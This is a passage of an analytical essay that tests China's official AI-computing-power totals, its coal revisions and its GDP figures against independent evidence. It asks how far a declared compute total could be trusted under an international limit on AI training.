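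MIIT has been building a live monitoring system, the China Computing Power Platform. The platform is also a marketplace, where more than 200 providers offer some 2,000 computing products to over 10,000 registered businesses. A provider that wants customers therefore has a reason to join and to make its capacity look good.

By August 2025 the ministry had connected 10 provincial-level platforms to the national one. GMT8 Press' *the scale of China's smart computing power* (2025) lists them as Shanxi, Liaoning, Shanghai, Jiangsu, Zhejiang, Shandong, Henan, Qinghai, Ningxia and Xinjiang. The ministry had not yet connected Beijing, Guangdong, Hebei, Inner Mongolia or Guizhou, although all five belong to the government's designated computing hubs. By September 2026 it had connected all 31.

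He Baohong, CAICT's chief engineer, told 央视新闻 that China can now get a clear count of its computing resources, which implies that it couldn't before. *我国实现一体化算力统筹监测* (林, 2026), an article from the industry newspaper 人民邮电报, lists unclear resource counts and slow monitoring among the problems that came with the rapid build-out.

A connection to all 31 provincial platforms can still leave out some data centres. In July 2026 Gao Wen, who directs Peng Cheng Laboratory, a research institute in Shenzhen, said that 70% of the country's computing resources were in a unified database that updates in real time. The National Data Administration uses this database, according to IT之家's *中国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS，算力设施整体上架率达71.4%* (2026). But by the administration's own count, the national monitoring platform covered 1,450 of 2,450 EFLOPS, or 59%, at the end of that month. Gao may have been counting all computing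 rather than only AI computing, or a different set of facilities.

Whichever is right, about 1,000 EFLOPS of the July total, or a million H100-equivalents, was outside the monitoring platform. The administration must have learned of this capacity in some other way, such as forms from operators or estimates from sales, but it did not say how.

Much of the unmonitored capacity is in the areas that Beijing has planned most closely, rather than in small, scattered sites. 高 and 向 report that the eight national hubs and three special zones that coordinate computing with electricity supply hold more than 85% of the country's AI capacity. Even if every monitored chip were in one of those places, they would also hold unmonitored capacity equal to at least 26% of the national total, or some 630 EFLOPS.

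It is unclear what an operator has to report and what happens if it reports nothing. In the 2023 plan, MIIT spoke of improving data collection and pushing large data centres to join the network, which sounds more like encouragement than a legal duty. The agencies also don't say in their announcements whether the totals include military, smuggled or overseas chips, though some of this can be inferred.

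Overseas chips are probably not in the total. For June 2026, IT之家 gives MIIT's regional shares as 55.9% in the east, 10.6% in the centre, 32.6% in the west and 0.9% in the north-east. These add up to 100%, leaving no share for machines that Chinese companies own or rent abroad.

Chips at military sites are probably missing as well, because the army has little reason to connect its computers to a civilian ministry's online marketplace. The totals presumably do include commercial data centres that do some work for the military.

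The published totals may or may not include smuggled chips. They give computing speed without the model or origin of the hardware, so an operator could count banned Nvidia chips without revealing that it had them, or leave them out to avoid questions. CAICT's old method, which relied on sales data, was more likely to miss them. An inventory by type and location would require operators to identify the chips, which would give them a much stronger incentive to stay silent.

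### Testing the 177%

Between June 2025 and June 2026, the official total rose by 1,397 EFLOPS, or about 1.41 million H100-equivalents. If the figures are taken literally, China added 1.8 times as much AI computing power in that year as it had accumulated by June 2025.

But a reported total can rise because a country installs more chips or because its statisticians find more of the chips that were already there:

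growth in the total = growth in hardware × growth in coverage

Suppose, for illustration, that MIIT counted 60% of China's AI capacity in June 2025 and all of it a year later. Coverage would have grown by a factor of 1.67, so hardware would have grown by only 66%, and China would have added 0.88 million H100-equivalents. If coverage had risen only from 60% to 80%, hardware would have grown by 108%, and China would have added 1.43 million. That is slightly more than the official figures imply, because MIIT would have missed some of the new chips too.

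The platform's expansion from 10 provinces to 31 is a weaker explanation for the change in the total than it looks. The 788 EFLOPS can't have come from the ten connected provinces alone, because CAICT's 2021 paper ranked Beijing, Guangdong and Shanghai as the top three for AI computing power, and only Shanghai was among the ten. MIIT must have had another source for the rest, just as the National Data Administration did for the unmonitored 1,000 EFLOPS in July 2026. Connecting Guangdong to the platform may have replaced an estimate with a measurement and barely changed the total.

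MIIT's 788 EFLOPS also looks reasonable next to IDC and Inspur's 725 EFLOPS for 2024. However, CAICT used IDC's shipment data for its own estimates in 2021. If MIIT still relied on that data in 2025, the two figures agree because they share a source, and their agreement is not good evidence that MIIT counted nearly everything.

The timing is more suspicious. The total rose by 802 EFLOPS in the second half of 2025, when the source changed from MIIT to the National Data Administration, but by only 595 in the first half of 2026. IDC and Inspur had forecast 1,037 EFLOPS for 2025, and the administration's count was 53% higher. Either they badly underestimated the build-out, or the administration found capacity that the forecasters don't track.

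The number of standard racks in all Chinese data centres grew by 27% in those same six months, from 10.85 million to 13.73 million, while AI capacity doubled. Capacity could have grown faster than the number of racks because new AI equipment provides far more computing speed per rack than older servers. But a wider survey would also have raised both numbers, so the rack count isn't enough to tell whether the increase came from new equipment or wider coverage.

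April to June 2026 is the only quarter with an MIIT figure at both ends. Assuming its pace held throughout the year to June 2026 gives a rough estimate of how much of the reported increase was new hardware. Growth of 16% a quarter compounds to about 82% a year, so China would have had about 1,200 EFLOPS in June 2025, not 788, and would have added about 1.0 million H100-equivalents of new hardware. If it had instead added a constant 101 EFLOPS a month, new hardware would total about 1.2 million. On either assumption, new chips account for most of the reported increase, and wider coverage accounts for the remaining 0.2 to 0.4 million H100-equivalents.

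No published source confirms this inference. It would be wrong if Chinese companies installed chips faster in late 2025 than in the spring of 2026, in which case the whole 1.41 million could be new. Outside estimates of how many chips China made and imported could narrow the range. MIIT doesn't seem to expect growth near 177% to continue. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reports that rate alongside the 9,800 EFLOPS target, which requires growth of only about 40% a year from June 2026.

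MIIT could answer the question by publishing the growth at facilities it counted on both dates. A declaration under an agreement would need that breakdown from the first year. Without it, a government that had bought 400,000 chips above its limit could claim it had owned them all along and had only just counted them.

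## Test whether the figures add up: the coal revision of 2015

Coal is a good case for judging how much a Chinese official total can miss, because the National Bureau of Statistics later published a revised count. In an ordinary year, the bureau collects returns from large firms and only samples small ones. Every four or five years, it holds an economic census that in principle covers every business in industry and services. The third census, for 2013, found a lot of coal use that the annual surveys had missed, especially in small firms.

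The bureau released the results in 2015 without explaining them. It raised its figure for coal consumption in 2012 from 3.5 billion tonnes to 4.1 billion, according to Dialogue Earth's *China's coal conundrum*. The first revised numbers came out in May but got little attention abroad until The New York Times put them on its front page in November, a few weeks before the Paris climate conference. The extra 600 million tonnes was more than 70% of what the United States burned in a year, AFP noted in *China raises coal use figures by billions of tonnes* (2015). Song Guojun, an environmental economist at Renmin University, told AFP that the official statistics had never included many coal users at county level and below.

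### Why the revision was 17%, 14% and 7%

The additional 600 million tonnes raised the coal consumption figure for 2012 by 17%. But the US Energy Information Administration's *Recent statistical revisions suggest higher historical coal consumption in China* (2015) put the increase at up to 14% for consumption and up to 7% for production.

The 17% measures weight and the 14% measures energy. A tonne of clean, hard coal gives much more heat than a tonne of coal with a lot of ash and water in it. If the revision raised the 2012 consumption figure by 17% in weight and at most 14% in energy, the extra coal apparently held no more than about four-fifths as much energy per tonne as the coal already counted.

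Poor quality can't be the whole explanation, though. Over the full period from 2000 to 2012, the research firm BNEF found that the revision added only 7% by weight but 11% by energy, according to an article by the environmental group NRDC. So the bureau must also have changed how much energy it assigned to coal it already knew about. It hasn't published its method.

The choice of unit can change the direction of a trend. China's first figures for 2014 showed coal use down 2.9% by weight, and the International Energy Agency (IEA) used this to estimate that the country's carbon dioxide emissions had fallen by about 1.5%. Measured by energy content, coal use was flat. Korsbakken, Peters and Andrew estimate in *Uncertainties around reductions in China's coal use and CO2 emissions* that emissions grew by 0.8%.

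The revision raised the production figures by less than the consumption figures because the old statistics already included a lot of coal that was recorded as mined or imported but not as used.

### The statistical error line

An *energy balance* is a ledger for a fuel. One side shows how much was available and the other shows where it went:

coal available = production + imports − exports − additions to stockpiles

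coal used = power stations + coking plants + factories + homes + other users

statistical error = coal available − coal used

In the old figures for 2012, the coal available exceeded the coal used by 7.8%, or 274 million tonnes, which implies about 3.79 billion tonnes available and 3.51 billion used. Korsbakken and colleagues point out that the United States and India were the only other countries whose total coal consumption exceeded this gap.

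No country's coal figures add up exactly, and small errors that switch between positive and negative from year to year are not worrying. China's error kept growing in the same direction. David Fridley of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory told NRDC that it was 55 million tonnes in 2009, so it grew fivefold in three years, while coal demand was growing by about 8.5% a year.

Either somebody had burned the missing coal without reporting it, or it was in unrecorded stockpiles, or it had never existed because mines had overstated their output. The error line alone isn't enough to tell which. But stockpiles were unlikely, because an industry estimate for 2015 put all the coal stored in China at a little over 300 million tonnes, and unrecorded piles would have had to grow by nearly that much in 2012 alone.

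The census confirmed that the unexplained coal had been burned. The error for 2013 was only 6 million tonnes in the revised balance, and the IEA's *Special data release with revisions for the People's Republic of China* explains that the bureau assigned most of this coal to industry.

The gap between recorded supply and consumption had accounted for less than half of the missing consumption. Of the 600 million tonnes added to the 2012 consumption figure, 274 million were already on the supply side. The other 326 million or so had been missing from both sides. A 7% rise in production of roughly 3.6 billion tonnes would supply about 250 million of that, and more if the extra coal was of low quality. When an unlicensed mine sells to an unregistered brick kiln, neither the output nor the use appears in the statistics, so the sale leaves no gap between supply and consumption.

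The provincial figures were a second warning. In 1990 the provinces' coal consumption added up to the national total, but by 2010 the two were 18% apart, according to *China's Coal Plan Needs Political Accountability and Accurate Statistical Reporting* (Tu, 2013). By 2012 the provinces reported about 4.4 billion tonnes, 24% more than the bureau did. The official explanation was double counting, for example by companies with sites in several provinces.

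The revised coal figure of 4.1 billion tonnes was closer to the provinces' total than to the bureau's earlier one. The central statisticians had been right to distrust the provinces' higher GDP totals, but an analyst who applied that lesson to coal would have trusted the wrong number. The provinces' coal figures weren't reliable either. *Changing carbon content of Chinese coal and implications for emissions of CO2* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2018) traces much of the discrepancy to the odd way four heavily industrialised provinces reported trade with other provinces.

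Tu published his warning in January 2013, more than two years before the revision. By then, the bureau had raised its figure for coal output in 2000 by 39% in two steps. *How modifications of China's energy data affect carbon mitigation targets*, by Zheng, Shan and colleagues, lists four successive figures for China's energy use in 2003: 1,318, 1,384, 1,528 and 1,562 million tonnes of coal equivalent.

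### Concealment, a coverage gap or self-correction

The revision is weak evidence that Beijing had been hiding its emissions. The bureau itself had published the balances that contained the growing gap, and it published the correction in the year of a climate summit. Dialogue Earth also reports that the revision raised non-fossil energy by an even larger percentage than coal, and a government that wanted to look green would have had little reason to hide its dams and wind farms.

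But the correction also partly served Beijing's interest. China had promised to cut its emissions per unit of GDP from the 2005 level, and the revision raised the figure for 2005 too. Zheng and colleagues calculate that the new data could delay China's targets by two years, but that they also leave room for more total emissions up to 2035.

Lauri Myllyvirta, then at Greenpeace, blamed local officials for part of the error. Many provinces were missing their targets for energy use per unit of GDP between 2010 and 2012, and they "fudged the numbers" to satisfy the central government, according to Carbon Pulse's *China's coal use up to 17% higher than reported* (2015). This would also explain the missing wind and hydropower, since the targets covered all energy. But the provinces were reporting more coal than the bureau, which is hard to reconcile with a widespread effort to report less. Local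 falsification may have distorted some returns, but it is unlikely to be the main cause of the error.

A coverage gap fits the evidence best. The chemical and cement industries account for 53% of the raw coal that the revision added between 2000 and 2012, and the figure for chemicals rose by 41%. The figure for power stations, which are large and easy to survey, fell by 6.3%. A survey that reaches big plants and misses small ones would produce roughly this pattern.

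NRDC reports BNEF's finding that most of the missing coal came from small illegal mines, which the government had often tried and failed to close. The statisticians may not have known about these mines, but the owners did, and they had good reason to avoid a survey. Statisticians can therefore report honestly and still miss output, largely because other people concealed it.

The fall in the error from 274 million tonnes to 6 million is good evidence that the census corrected a real fault. Fridley thought another surprise that large was unlikely, because the bureau had now collected energy data below county level twice. Yet the censuses of 2004, 2008 and 2013 all led to higher coal figures, whereas random sampling errors would have gone both ways. The bureau kept finding the same kind of omissions and then returning to annual surveys with the same weakness. *Assessment to China's Recent Emission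 Pattern Shifts* (Guan, 2021) records that the bureau also changed its energy data for 2014 to 2017 after the fourth census.

The revisions changed growth rates much less than totals. Korsbakken and colleagues found that the censuses changed reported annual growth in coal energy by an average of only 0.38 percentage points, and that about a third of the changes were downward. If a survey misses a similar share every year, it can still show fairly accurately whether the total is rising. That is some help to a climate analyst looking for a peak, but a cap on chips depends on an accurate total.

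A more recent revision is harder to describe as self-correction. China aimed to cut carbon emissions per unit of GDP by 18% between 2020 and 2025. Its annual reports implied a cut of only 12.4%, but the five-year plan published in March 2026 gave the figure as 17.7%.

In *China's new carbon metric leaves Germany-sized gap in its emissions*, Myllyvirta (2026) shows that the government changed which emissions it counts, with little explanation beyond a footnote. The new figures imply that emissions grew by 690 million tonnes over the five years, compared with 1,430 million under the old definition. The change in definition seems to explain about half of the difference, leaving 380 million tonnes unexplained.

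No census prompted this change, and it brought China close to a target it had been missing. The 2015 episode therefore gives little reason to expect Beijing to publish a correction when a target is at stake. But Myllyvirta found the gap by adding up China's own fuel and production statistics, which is a good argument for requiring a state to publish the components of any total it declares.

### How much carbon is in a tonne

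In August 2015, between the quiet release of the coal figures and the headlines about them, a paper in *Nature* pushed estimates of China's emissions in the other direction. Emissions from coal depend on more than the amount burned:

carbon emitted = tonnes of coal × carbon per tonne × share of the carbon that burns

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2015), in *Reduced carbon emission estimates from fossil fuel combustion and cement production*, distrusted the data on energy consumption, so they estimated it from supply data. Their total for 2000 to 2012 was 10% higher than in the national statistics. But measurements from 602 coal samples and 4,243 mines suggested that a tonne of Chinese coal released only about 0.5 tonnes of carbon. The default value they took from the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, was 0.713. Their estimate of China's emissions in 2013 was 14% below that of EDGAR, a leading international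 database.

Teng and Zhu (2015), in *Which estimation is more accurate?*, replied that 0.713 is the IPCC's value for coking coal, the highest of its five grades, and that the lowest is 0.322, so it made no sense to compare an average of all Chinese coal with the best grade. China's own inventory for 2005 had used 0.533. Liu and colleagues had put their total 12% below that inventory, but when Teng and Zhu compared the same activities, the difference shrank to between 6% and 8%. Zhu worked at a research institute under the commission that had submitted the inventory, so the reply was partly a defence of the commission's own work, but the arithmetic supports it. The headline claim that Chinese coal was "40 per cent lower" than the default is also wrong, since 0.5 is only 30% below 0.713.

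Chen and colleagues largely reconciled the two sides. They worked backwards from metered electricity output to the carbon in the coal that power stations burned, and found that carbon per tonne of coal fell by 7.7% between 2002 and 2012. Their estimates are within 1% of the official inventory for 2005 and within 2% of the Nature paper's figure for 2012. Liu and colleagues had measured recent coal accurately but wrongly applied the result to earlier years. Part of the decline came in 2008, when the government let small mines, which generally dig poorer coal, reopen during a shortage.

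An analyst who applied this year's average chip speed to an old chip inventory would repeat the mistake of Liu and colleagues.

### The mines that closed on paper

The coal that the 2013 census found had mostly escaped a survey. In the late 1990s coal went missing because of a limit.

China's coal output reached a record 1.374 billion tonnes in 1996, and small township mines dug 45% of it, according to UNECE (2001), a UN body. Supply exceeded demand, and Beijing began a campaign to close small mines and capped national production. By the end of 2000 it reported that 46,000 of the 74,000 mines operating in 1997 had shut. Reported output fell to 998 million tonnes in 2000.

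Many of the nominally closed mines were still working. Local governments wanted the tax revenue and under-reported the coal mined in their areas, according to China Brief's *China's Botched Coal Statistics*. Even the state-run *China Coal News* carried stories about mines reopening. Sinton (2001), in *Accuracy and Reliability of China's Energy Statistics*, suspected that the statistics bureau either had no estimates for these mines or could not report them. Publishing their output would have contradicted the government's announcement that they were shut. The bureau also had fewer than six people compiling national energy statistics.

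Sinton applied the same test to earlier coal figures. China apparently used 195 million tonnes more coal than it produced in 1999, and 175 million more in 2000. Stockpiles fell by only about enough to cover its net exports, which left 370 million tonnes with no recorded source. If half the closed mines had reopened and each dug a typical 8,000 tonnes a year, they would have produced some 183 million tonnes a year, almost exactly the average annual gap. Sinton calls the calculation hypothetical, but it shows that there were enough closed mines for reopenings to explain the gap.

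The coal balance showed more supply than use in 2012 and more use than supply in 1999. The campaign gave mine operators a strong reason to keep their output out of the records, while their customers had less reason to hide their use. The direction of the error thus indicated whether supply or use was under-reported.

Sinton concluded that the reported consumption was probably close to the truth, which turned out to be optimistic. The bureau's later revisions added about 390 million tonnes to output for 2000, raising it to roughly the 1996 peak. This largely erased the collapse that researchers had tried to explain by efficiency gains and a changing economy. The balance had shown a gap of about 175 million tonnes for 2000, again a little less than half of what was missing. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but they are a reason not to treat an unexplained gap as the size of the whole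 omission.

Satellite data provided a check on China's coal statistics that Chinese officials could not alter. Burning coal releases nitrogen oxides, and the GOME satellite instrument measured nitrogen dioxide over the North China Plain. *Verification of energy consumption in China*, by Akimoto, Ohara and colleagues, compared these measurements for 1996 to 2002 with the emissions implied by three sets of coal statistics. The satellite data showed a rise of about 50%, while the provincial figures implied 25%, the IEA's implied 15%, and China's national total implied even less.

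Akimoto and colleagues judged that the provincial figures could be within the uncertainty of the measurements but that the other two sets were too low, and they advised against using either of those for emissions work in this period. The satellite data couldn't show how many tonnes of coal were missing, because vehicles and other fuels also produce nitrogen oxides, but they were enough to reject the national trend.

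This episode is the closer precedent for a cap on compute. Higher authorities imposed a limit, local governments lost revenue if they obeyed it, and sites that had officially closed kept running. The penalty also mattered, because there is little need to hide a breach that carries no penalty. Beijing set new production caps for 2012 as guidelines without real sanctions, and Tu cites coal industry association figures that put Inner Mongolia 18% over its cap and Shanxi 12% over.

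The comparison between coal and AI chips is imperfect. Villages can't make AI chips the way they can dig coal, so an inspector has far fewer sources of supply to watch. But Beijing wanted the mines closed, whereas it might be content to leave hidden chips running.

### A coal-sized omission in compute

Suppose that China declared the 2,185 EFLOPS it announced for June 2026, and that the true total was 17% higher:

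- Omitted capacity: 0.17 × 2,185 ≈ 371 EFLOPS.
- In chips: 371 × 10^18 ÷ (989 × 10^12) ≈ 375,000 H100-equivalents.
- One training run at 40% of full speed for 90 days: 371 × 10^18 × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP.

The threshold in the EU's AI Act is 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. These laws impose duties on developers but don't forbid larger runs, as some proposals would. In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre suggests an international ceiling of 10^27 FLOP. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the same year, would ban training above 10^24 FLOP.

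| Threshold | FLOP | Omitted chips could exceed it by a factor of | H100-equivalents needed to reach it in 90 days | Share of the declared total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | 10^24 | 1,200 | 325 | 0.015% |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | 120 | 3,250 | 0.15% |
| SB 53 | 10^26 | 12 | 32,500 | 1.5% |
| Aguirre's ceiling | 10^27 | 1.2 | 325,000 | 15% |

An omission as large as the one in the coal data would therefore be enough to break any of these limits. Climate analysts could tolerate a 17% error in the level of coal use because they cared mostly about the trend and about total global emissions, but a single hidden training run could defeat the purpose of a compute agreement.

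The calculation assumes that all the omitted chips could work on one model. If they were as scattered as the kilns and workshops of 2012, with a few dozen in each of thousands of firms and laboratories, combining them would be very difficult. A 17% omission scattered this way might be less dangerous than a 1.5% omission in one building. Negotiators would need to know how the uncounted chips were distributed as well as how many there were.

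A census would also be too slow to correct the figures. China could add questions about chips, and the census for 2023 already asked about firms' digital activities, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Communiqué on the Fifth National Economic Census (No. 1)*. But the coal findings of the 2013 census took about two years to reach the public. China's reported AI capacity nearly tripled in the year to June 2026. At that rate, a correction published two years late would cover only a small share of the capacity then in use.

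More frequent balances would help, but they would have to be very precise. After the 2015 revision, supply and use in the 2013 coal balance differed by about 0.1%. The same error in China's declared compute would be about 2,200 H100-equivalents, enough to pass the draft treaty's limit in two weeks and the EU's threshold in about four and a half months. Any chips missing from both the supply records and the inventory would add to that amount without showing up in the balance.

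## Compare the figure with independent indicators: the dispute over GDP

An analyst needs evidence from outside the declaration to find chips that are missing from both the supply records and the inventory. One common kind is a *proxy indicator*, a separately measured quantity, such as night-time light, that should move with the reported one. Economists have tested China's GDP this way for decades, and their results still differ widely.

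The National Bureau of Statistics put growth in 2025 at 5.0%, in line with the government's target of "about 5%". BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, thinks the true rate was roughly one percentage point lower (*In China, official 2025 GDP figure aligns with target*, 2026). Rosen, Wright and colleagues at the research firm Rhodium Group estimate growth of between 2.5% and 3% (*China's Economy*, 2025).

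Other forecasters come close to the official number. The World Bank estimated 4.9% for 2025, according to Gulf Today's *World Bank says China's economy stayed firm in Q3* (2025). Goldman Sachs and Citigroup matched the official 5% for 2024, according to Gordon's *China's economic data is famously unreliable* (2025). But the World Bank's agreement is weak evidence because the bank works from China's official data, as Rhodium Group's *The Strategic Logic of China's Economic Data* (2025) points out.

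The gap has continued into 2026. The bureau reported second-quarter growth of 4.3%, while BOFIT's *China's GDP growth slows in second quarter* (2026) estimated 3.1%, within a band from 1.2% to 4.7%. The official figure was below the year's target range of 4.5% to 5%, so the bureau does not always report growth that meets the target. China Daily's *Real growth story unfolds beyond aggregate numbers* (2026) puts official growth for the first three quarters at 4.6%.

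### Rhodium and the investment data

Rosen and colleagues recalculate GDP growth by estimating how many percentage points each kind of spending added. The official column below covers the first three quarters of 2025, and theirs covers the full year.

| | Official | Rhodium |
|---|---|---|
| Household consumption | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Government consumption | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Investment | 0.9 | −1.2 to −0.7 |
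| Net exports | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Growth (%) | 5.2 | 2.5 to 3.0 |

The bureau publishes only total consumption, so the split in the official column is Rhodium's estimate. For their own column, Rosen and colleagues used retail sales, government budgets and customs data. Nearly all of this is also official Chinese data, so they are mostly testing one set of government figures against another.

Investment accounts for about three-quarters of the disagreement. China publishes two measures of it. *Fixed asset investment* is a monthly series that includes purchases of land and used equipment, and it fell by 3.8% in 2025, the first annual decline on record. *Gross capital formation*, the measure used in GDP, excludes those purchases but includes changes in firms' stocks of unsold goods. Kalwasiński (2026) calculates in *All quiet on the Eastern front* that this second measure implied investment had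 grown by about 2% after inflation.

Falling prices explain some of the difference, because the GDP measure is adjusted for price changes and the monthly series is not. Yicai Global's *Is the Chinese Economy Running Out of Gas?* (2025) estimates that this adjustment turns a 0.5% fall in investment in the first three quarters into a 1.8% rise. But investment fell by about 15% in the fourth quarter, so the same 2.3-point adjustment would still leave it down by about 1.5% for the full year. If investment is about 40% of GDP, calculating its contribution from that fall instead of using the official contribution would lower GDP growth to roughly 3.6%, between the estimates of BOFIT and Rhodium. This calculation is rough because it leaves out other differences between the two measures. For example, BOFIT suspects that growing stocks of unsold goods made up part of the official increase.

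The monthly series may also have fallen because officials stopped exaggerating. In 2025 Beijing campaigned against "destructive competition", in which too many firms and cities build the same factories. Kalwasiński points out that local governments could then show they were complying by reporting less investment, and thinks that removing old exaggeration probably explains most of the gap between the two measures. If so, Rhodium's estimate for 2025 is too low, because it treats a correction of old data as a fall in real activity. Rosen and colleagues themselves accept that the series overstated investment in earlier years.

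They also have evidence of a real decline. Developers were starting less than a quarter as much new building as at the peak in early 2021, and credit was growing at its slowest rate on record. Kalwasiński also mentions a less innocent explanation, that the bureau could not have reported 5% growth if the GDP measure had fallen as far as the monthly one. Outsiders can't tell how much each explanation contributes. For a negotiator, the episode is a warning that officials can switch between overstating and understating figures within a year when Beijing changes what it rewards, as it would by accepting a limit on chips.

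### BOFIT and the price deflator

BOFIT accepts the official figure for *nominal GDP*, which is output at current prices, and questions only the *deflator*, the price index that statisticians use to remove inflation:

real growth ≈ nominal growth − change in the deflator

In the third quarter of 2025, nominal GDP grew by 3.7% and the bureau reported real growth of 4.8%, which implies that prices fell by about 1.1%. BOFIT calculates seven deflators of its own. Some apply published price indices to each sector, while the others use a statistical method that condenses many price series into a few common movements. According to BOFIT's *Official figures on track to meet China's GDP target* (2025), the first approach gave average real growth of 3.5% and the second 5.7%. These estimates imply that prices rose by about 0.2% or fell by about 2%, respectively.

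The average of all seven estimates was only a tenth of a point below the official figure for that quarter. BOFIT's "one point lower" for the whole year is therefore an average of results that can differ by two points.

BOFIT's method can't detect invented output, because a factory's false sales would already be in nominal GDP. Its estimate and Rhodium's therefore support each other less than they seem to. BOFIT may have found a fault in the prices while Rhodium found one in the quantities, so true growth could be lower than BOFIT estimates.

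Rosen and colleagues also argue that no economy has recorded 5% real growth during years of persistent deflation. China's deflation had by then lasted ten quarters. Their claim is probably too strong, since American output grew quickly in the 1870s and 1880s while prices fell. Falling prices can conceal real growth, as they did in China's car market in the third quarter of 2025, when Yicai Global reports that the number of cars sold rose by 14% but their total value did not change. However, this was one industry in a price war, so the example can't establish what happened in the whole economy.

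### The case for the official figures

*Is China Really Growing at 5 Percent?* (Barcelona, Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues, 2025), a study by four economists at the US Federal Reserve Board, found that official figures had not overstated China's recent growth. The economists combined a large set of indicators, including industrial production, property data and other countries' records of their exports to China, and derived an alternative growth rate from the movement these series had in common. This rate stayed close to the official one from 2020 to the end of 2024.

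The result assumes that official GDP gets the long-run trend right. Barcelona and colleagues take the trend from official GDP and use the other indicators only to estimate fluctuations around it. If China had overstated growth by two percentage points every year, the overstatement would be part of the trend and the method would miss it. The method is better at detecting a sudden exaggeration, such as a bad year that the bureau reported as a normal one.

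A San Francisco Fed tracker that also measures deviations from trend does suggest an overstatement in 2022, according to Econbrowser's *Official GDP vs. Alternatives* (2026).

### Tax receipts

In *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019) used revenue from value-added tax (VAT) because local officials would lose money by inflating it. Until 2016 the central government took 75% of this tax, so a city that reported revenue it hadn't collected would still have had to pay Beijing's share. The tax authorities could also compare buyers' and sellers' invoices by computer, which made evasion difficult.

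If the tax rules stay the same, VAT receipts should grow at the same rate as output. Between 2009 and 2016, receipts from industry grew by an average of 5.3% a year, 3.4 percentage points more slowly than official industrial output. Industry was about a third of the economy, so correcting industrial output alone lowers GDP growth for 2010 to 2016 by 1.1 points a year. Chen and colleagues made similar corrections to wholesale and retail trade and then to construction, which brought the total reduction to 1.8 points a year.

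This correction applies to nominal growth, the figure that BOFIT accepts. It is a reason to think that nominal GDP can be exaggerated, but it covers an earlier period, so it doesn't show that BOFIT is wrong about 2025.

Tax receipts also fall when the government cuts taxes. In 2009 China let firms nationwide deduct the VAT they had paid on equipment, and from 2012 it extended deductions to some services. Chen and colleagues started their correction in 2010 to avoid the first change and calculated that the second was too small to matter. If they underestimated the effect of either change, their estimate of the exaggeration is too high.

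The provinces that admitted falsifying their figures offer a rare chance to test the method. Chen and colleagues calculated that reported GDP in 2015 was 9% too high in Liaoning and 15% too high in Inner Mongolia. After the scandals, Liaoning lowered its figure by 22% and Inner Mongolia by 11%. The method correctly identified both provinces as overstating GDP, but its estimates of the amounts were far off, although Liaoning's new leaders may have lowered their figure too much.

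Chen and colleagues argue that Beijing published a false national figure largely because local officials had misled it. They don't accuse the bureau of inventing growth. By their account, the bureau had long adjusted the provinces' numbers downwards, and its adjustments were roughly right until about 2008. Local officials then exaggerated more, but the bureau did not increase its correction.

### Figures that are too smooth

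Nakamura, Steinsson and Liu checked official statistics against household spending in *Are Chinese Growth and Inflation Too Smooth?* (2016). As families grow richer, they spend a smaller share of their budget on basics such as grain, a relationship called an Engel curve. If that share falls more slowly than official income growth implies, people are probably getting richer more slowly than the statistics show.

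They found that true growth from 1995 to 2011 varied more than the official series showed. The bureau had understated growth in some years and overstated it in others, so its long-run average could still be about right.

The pattern became more extreme in the following decade. Rhodium combined 103 official series on industrial output and found growth of 0 to 1% in the summer of 2015 and 10 to 11% in early 2017, according to South China Morning Post's *China 'smoothing' of economic data is distorting global growth and policy responses*. Official GDP growth was 6.9% in the first period and 6.8% in the second. Industry made up a third of the economy, so a ten-point swing should have moved GDP growth by about three points, unless an opposite change in services offset it.

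Barcelona and colleagues agree that the official series was implausibly smooth before the pandemic. By the late 2010s, China's reported growth was among the steadiest in a sample of 109 economies, but since 2020 it has been about as variable as the typical economy's.

Smoothing would help a country hide a sudden build-up. If it bought 200,000 chips in one quarter and declared them in equal parts over two years, its final total would be correct, but at the end of the first quarter it would have 175,000 undeclared chips.

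### Night-time light

In 2007 Li Keqiang, then party secretary of Liaoning and later premier, told the US ambassador that GDP figures were "man-made" and "for reference only". He preferred to watch electricity, rail freight and bank loans. The Economist later averaged the growth of all three into a "Li Keqiang index", but nobody had shown that the three should be weighted equally.

Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin (2017), in *China's GDP Growth May be Understated*, used satellite images of light at night to set the weights. Night light increases with economic activity, and its errors come from sources unrelated to Chinese officials, such as weather and ageing sensors. An indicator that closely follows light across provinces therefore probably follows real activity. For 2004 to 2013, this method gave bank loans 59% of the weight, electricity 33% and rail freight only 8%.

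The reweighted index put growth in late 2015 at 8.2%, compared with an official 6.6% on the same scale. Rail freight had collapsed that year, alarming many observers, but bank lending was still growing fast. When the three economists added GDP to the indicators, the estimate fell to 7.2%.

The conclusion that China had understated its growth thus rests heavily on bank loans. Two years later, Chen and colleagues used several of the same indicators but dropped loans, partly because their statistical tests favoured doing so. The relationship between lending and growth had also changed after late 2008, when Beijing launched a huge stimulus and local governments began borrowing heavily to build infrastructure. Without loans, they found that official growth figures for 2014 to 2016 were 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points too high.

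Clark and colleagues had found that the weight on loans was similar before and after the financial crisis. That is a fair defence, but Chen and colleagues have the better argument about 2015. State-owned banks dominate lending in China, and the government tells them to lend more when it is worried about a slowdown, so a weak economy can make loans grow quickly.

The light data has its own problems. A more sensitive satellite came into use in 2010 and made the whole country appear to brighten. Nationally, growth in light did not correlate with official GDP growth from year to year, so Clark and colleagues had to rely on differences between provinces. They also scaled their index to official GDP growth up to 2012, so their result would include any exaggeration that had been in the official figures all along.

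Martínez used night-time light to compare reported GDP growth across political systems. When light grows by 10%, reported GDP grows by about 2.7% in free countries and 3.6% in countries that are not free, according to Money and Banking's *Illuminating GDP*. After testing many other explanations, Martínez concluded in a working paper that autocracies exaggerate their growth by 15 to 30%. The version published in 2022 raised the estimate to about 35%.

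If growth were overstated by 35%, a reported 5% would mean true growth of about 3.7%. But the 35% is an average over many countries, and China is an outlier in the data, with much faster reported growth than its night-time light would predict. The study is good evidence that governments with few critics at home tend to exaggerate growth, though it can't establish how much China did so in 2025.

### Data that Beijing withholds

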